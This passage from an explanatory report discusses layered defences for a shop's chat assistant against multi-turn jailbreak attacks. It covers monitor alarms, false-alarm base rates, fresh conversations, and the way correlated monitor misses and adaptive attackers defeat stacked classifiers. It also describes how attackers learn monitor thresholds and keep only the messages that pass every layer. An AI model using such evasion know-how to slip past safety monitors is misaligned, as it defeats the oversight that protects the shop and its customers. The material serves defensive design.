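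| Fresh conversation | A long history is affecting the replies, but the current task is legitimate | It gives an attacker a new try, without the earlier refusals |
| Human review | The case is serious and unclear | It is slow, exposes private conversations and overwhelms staff |
| Account action | Strong evidence over several requests | An honest user loses access, or an attacker opens another account |

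When 8% of alarms are real, an alarm justifies a closer check and little else. If the shop banned every flagged customer, it would ban about 11 honest ones for each attacker. Suppose a stronger monitor rechecks the alarms, keeping 90% of the real ones and dismissing 95% of the false ones. About 810 real alarms and 500 false ones remain, so 62% are real. That is high enough for human review but still too low for an automatic ban.

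The response can also depend on the kind of risk. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) returns a category and a confidence score with each verdict, so an application can block a clear cyberattack request at once and send an uncertain request for regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a person. The shop's assistant could withhold a reply about future sales while the check runs. If the alarm concerns an email the assistant is about to send, the application should hold it, since a delay does little harm and nobody can recall the email once it is sent.

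Restating the rule means placing the shop's instruction next to the latest message, so the model doesn't have to rely on text from many turns back. This takes little computation and barely affects honest customers. But in Kariyappa and Suh's tests, models sometimes broke a rule immediately after a warning, so the application should check the new reply before sending it.

Starting a fresh conversation removes whatever the attacker has built up, including invented promises and a long run of helpful answers. But if the monitor's score also resets to zero, the restart helps the attacker more than the shop. The application should carry over the score and a neutral summary of the customer's legitimate task.

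THRD's permanent refusal solves that problem within one conversation. Without it, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2%, because some attackers recovered after a refusal. But an honest customer who triggers the refusal can't continue the conversation either. The shop could instead refuse everything about future sales for the rest of the chat and still answer questions about coffee machines. Ma and colleagues suggest reversible measures for general-purpose systems but didn't test any.

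The customer may learn from any response. If the assistant becomes noticeably slower or stricter at turn 6, an attacker knows to stop at turn 5 next time. Like a refusal, an alarm can also confirm a guess, so the application should trigger it based on the subject being discussed rather than on a match with the real date.

### Combining layers

An organization could order its defences by what they cost and what they can undo. Limits on data and tools come first because they work even if the attack goes undetected. The model's training handles most of the remaining requests. An inexpensive monitor checks every exchange, a stronger one reads the whole conversation after an alarm, and staff review only the cases still unresolved. Linking conversations makes sense only when the secrets being protected justify the loss of privacy.

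It is tempting to multiply the layers' miss rates. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If m is the miss rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m).

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both monitors, more than five times the 1% that would if their misses were independent. If the monitors always miss the same attacks, the second catches nothing new and 10% still get through.

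Different monitors will probably miss many of the same attacks, because they are often trained on similar data, run on related models and receive the same text. Sheta and Masoudi ran Llama Guard 3 on the successful Crescendo attacks, using only the user's messages, and its AUC was 0.15 with groups of three. Llama Guard 3 works differently from the gradient detector, yet both ranked these attacks as safer than ordinary chats, probably because neither received the replies.

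Attackers also make the layers' failures more correlated. An attacker who can keep trying will discard every message that any layer stops and build on those that pass them all. Layers that seem independent when tested on a fixed set of attacks may still fail together against this attacker.

Adding monitors can also add false alarms. If either of two monitors can block a reply and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, together they may flag up to 2%. Blocking only when both flag a conversation reduces false alarms but lets through every attack that either one misses. The closer check described above has the same problem, and it also removes fewer false alarms if it reacts to the same harmless words as the first monitor. It might then dismiss only half of them instead of 95%, and just 14% of the remaining alarms would be real.

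Monitoring layers help most when they depend on different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their external classifier picked up partly different signals, and that combining them worked better than using either alone. A tester can check how much the layers overlap by running every attack against all of them, recording which layers catch each attack, and counting the attacks that every layer misses. The test should include an attacker who adapts to the whole system.

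For the shop, keeping the date out of the assistant's input may help more than adding a third classifier that reads the same chat. The date could still get in, for instance if an employee pastes it into a product description, but not because a customer is persuasive or a conversation runs long.
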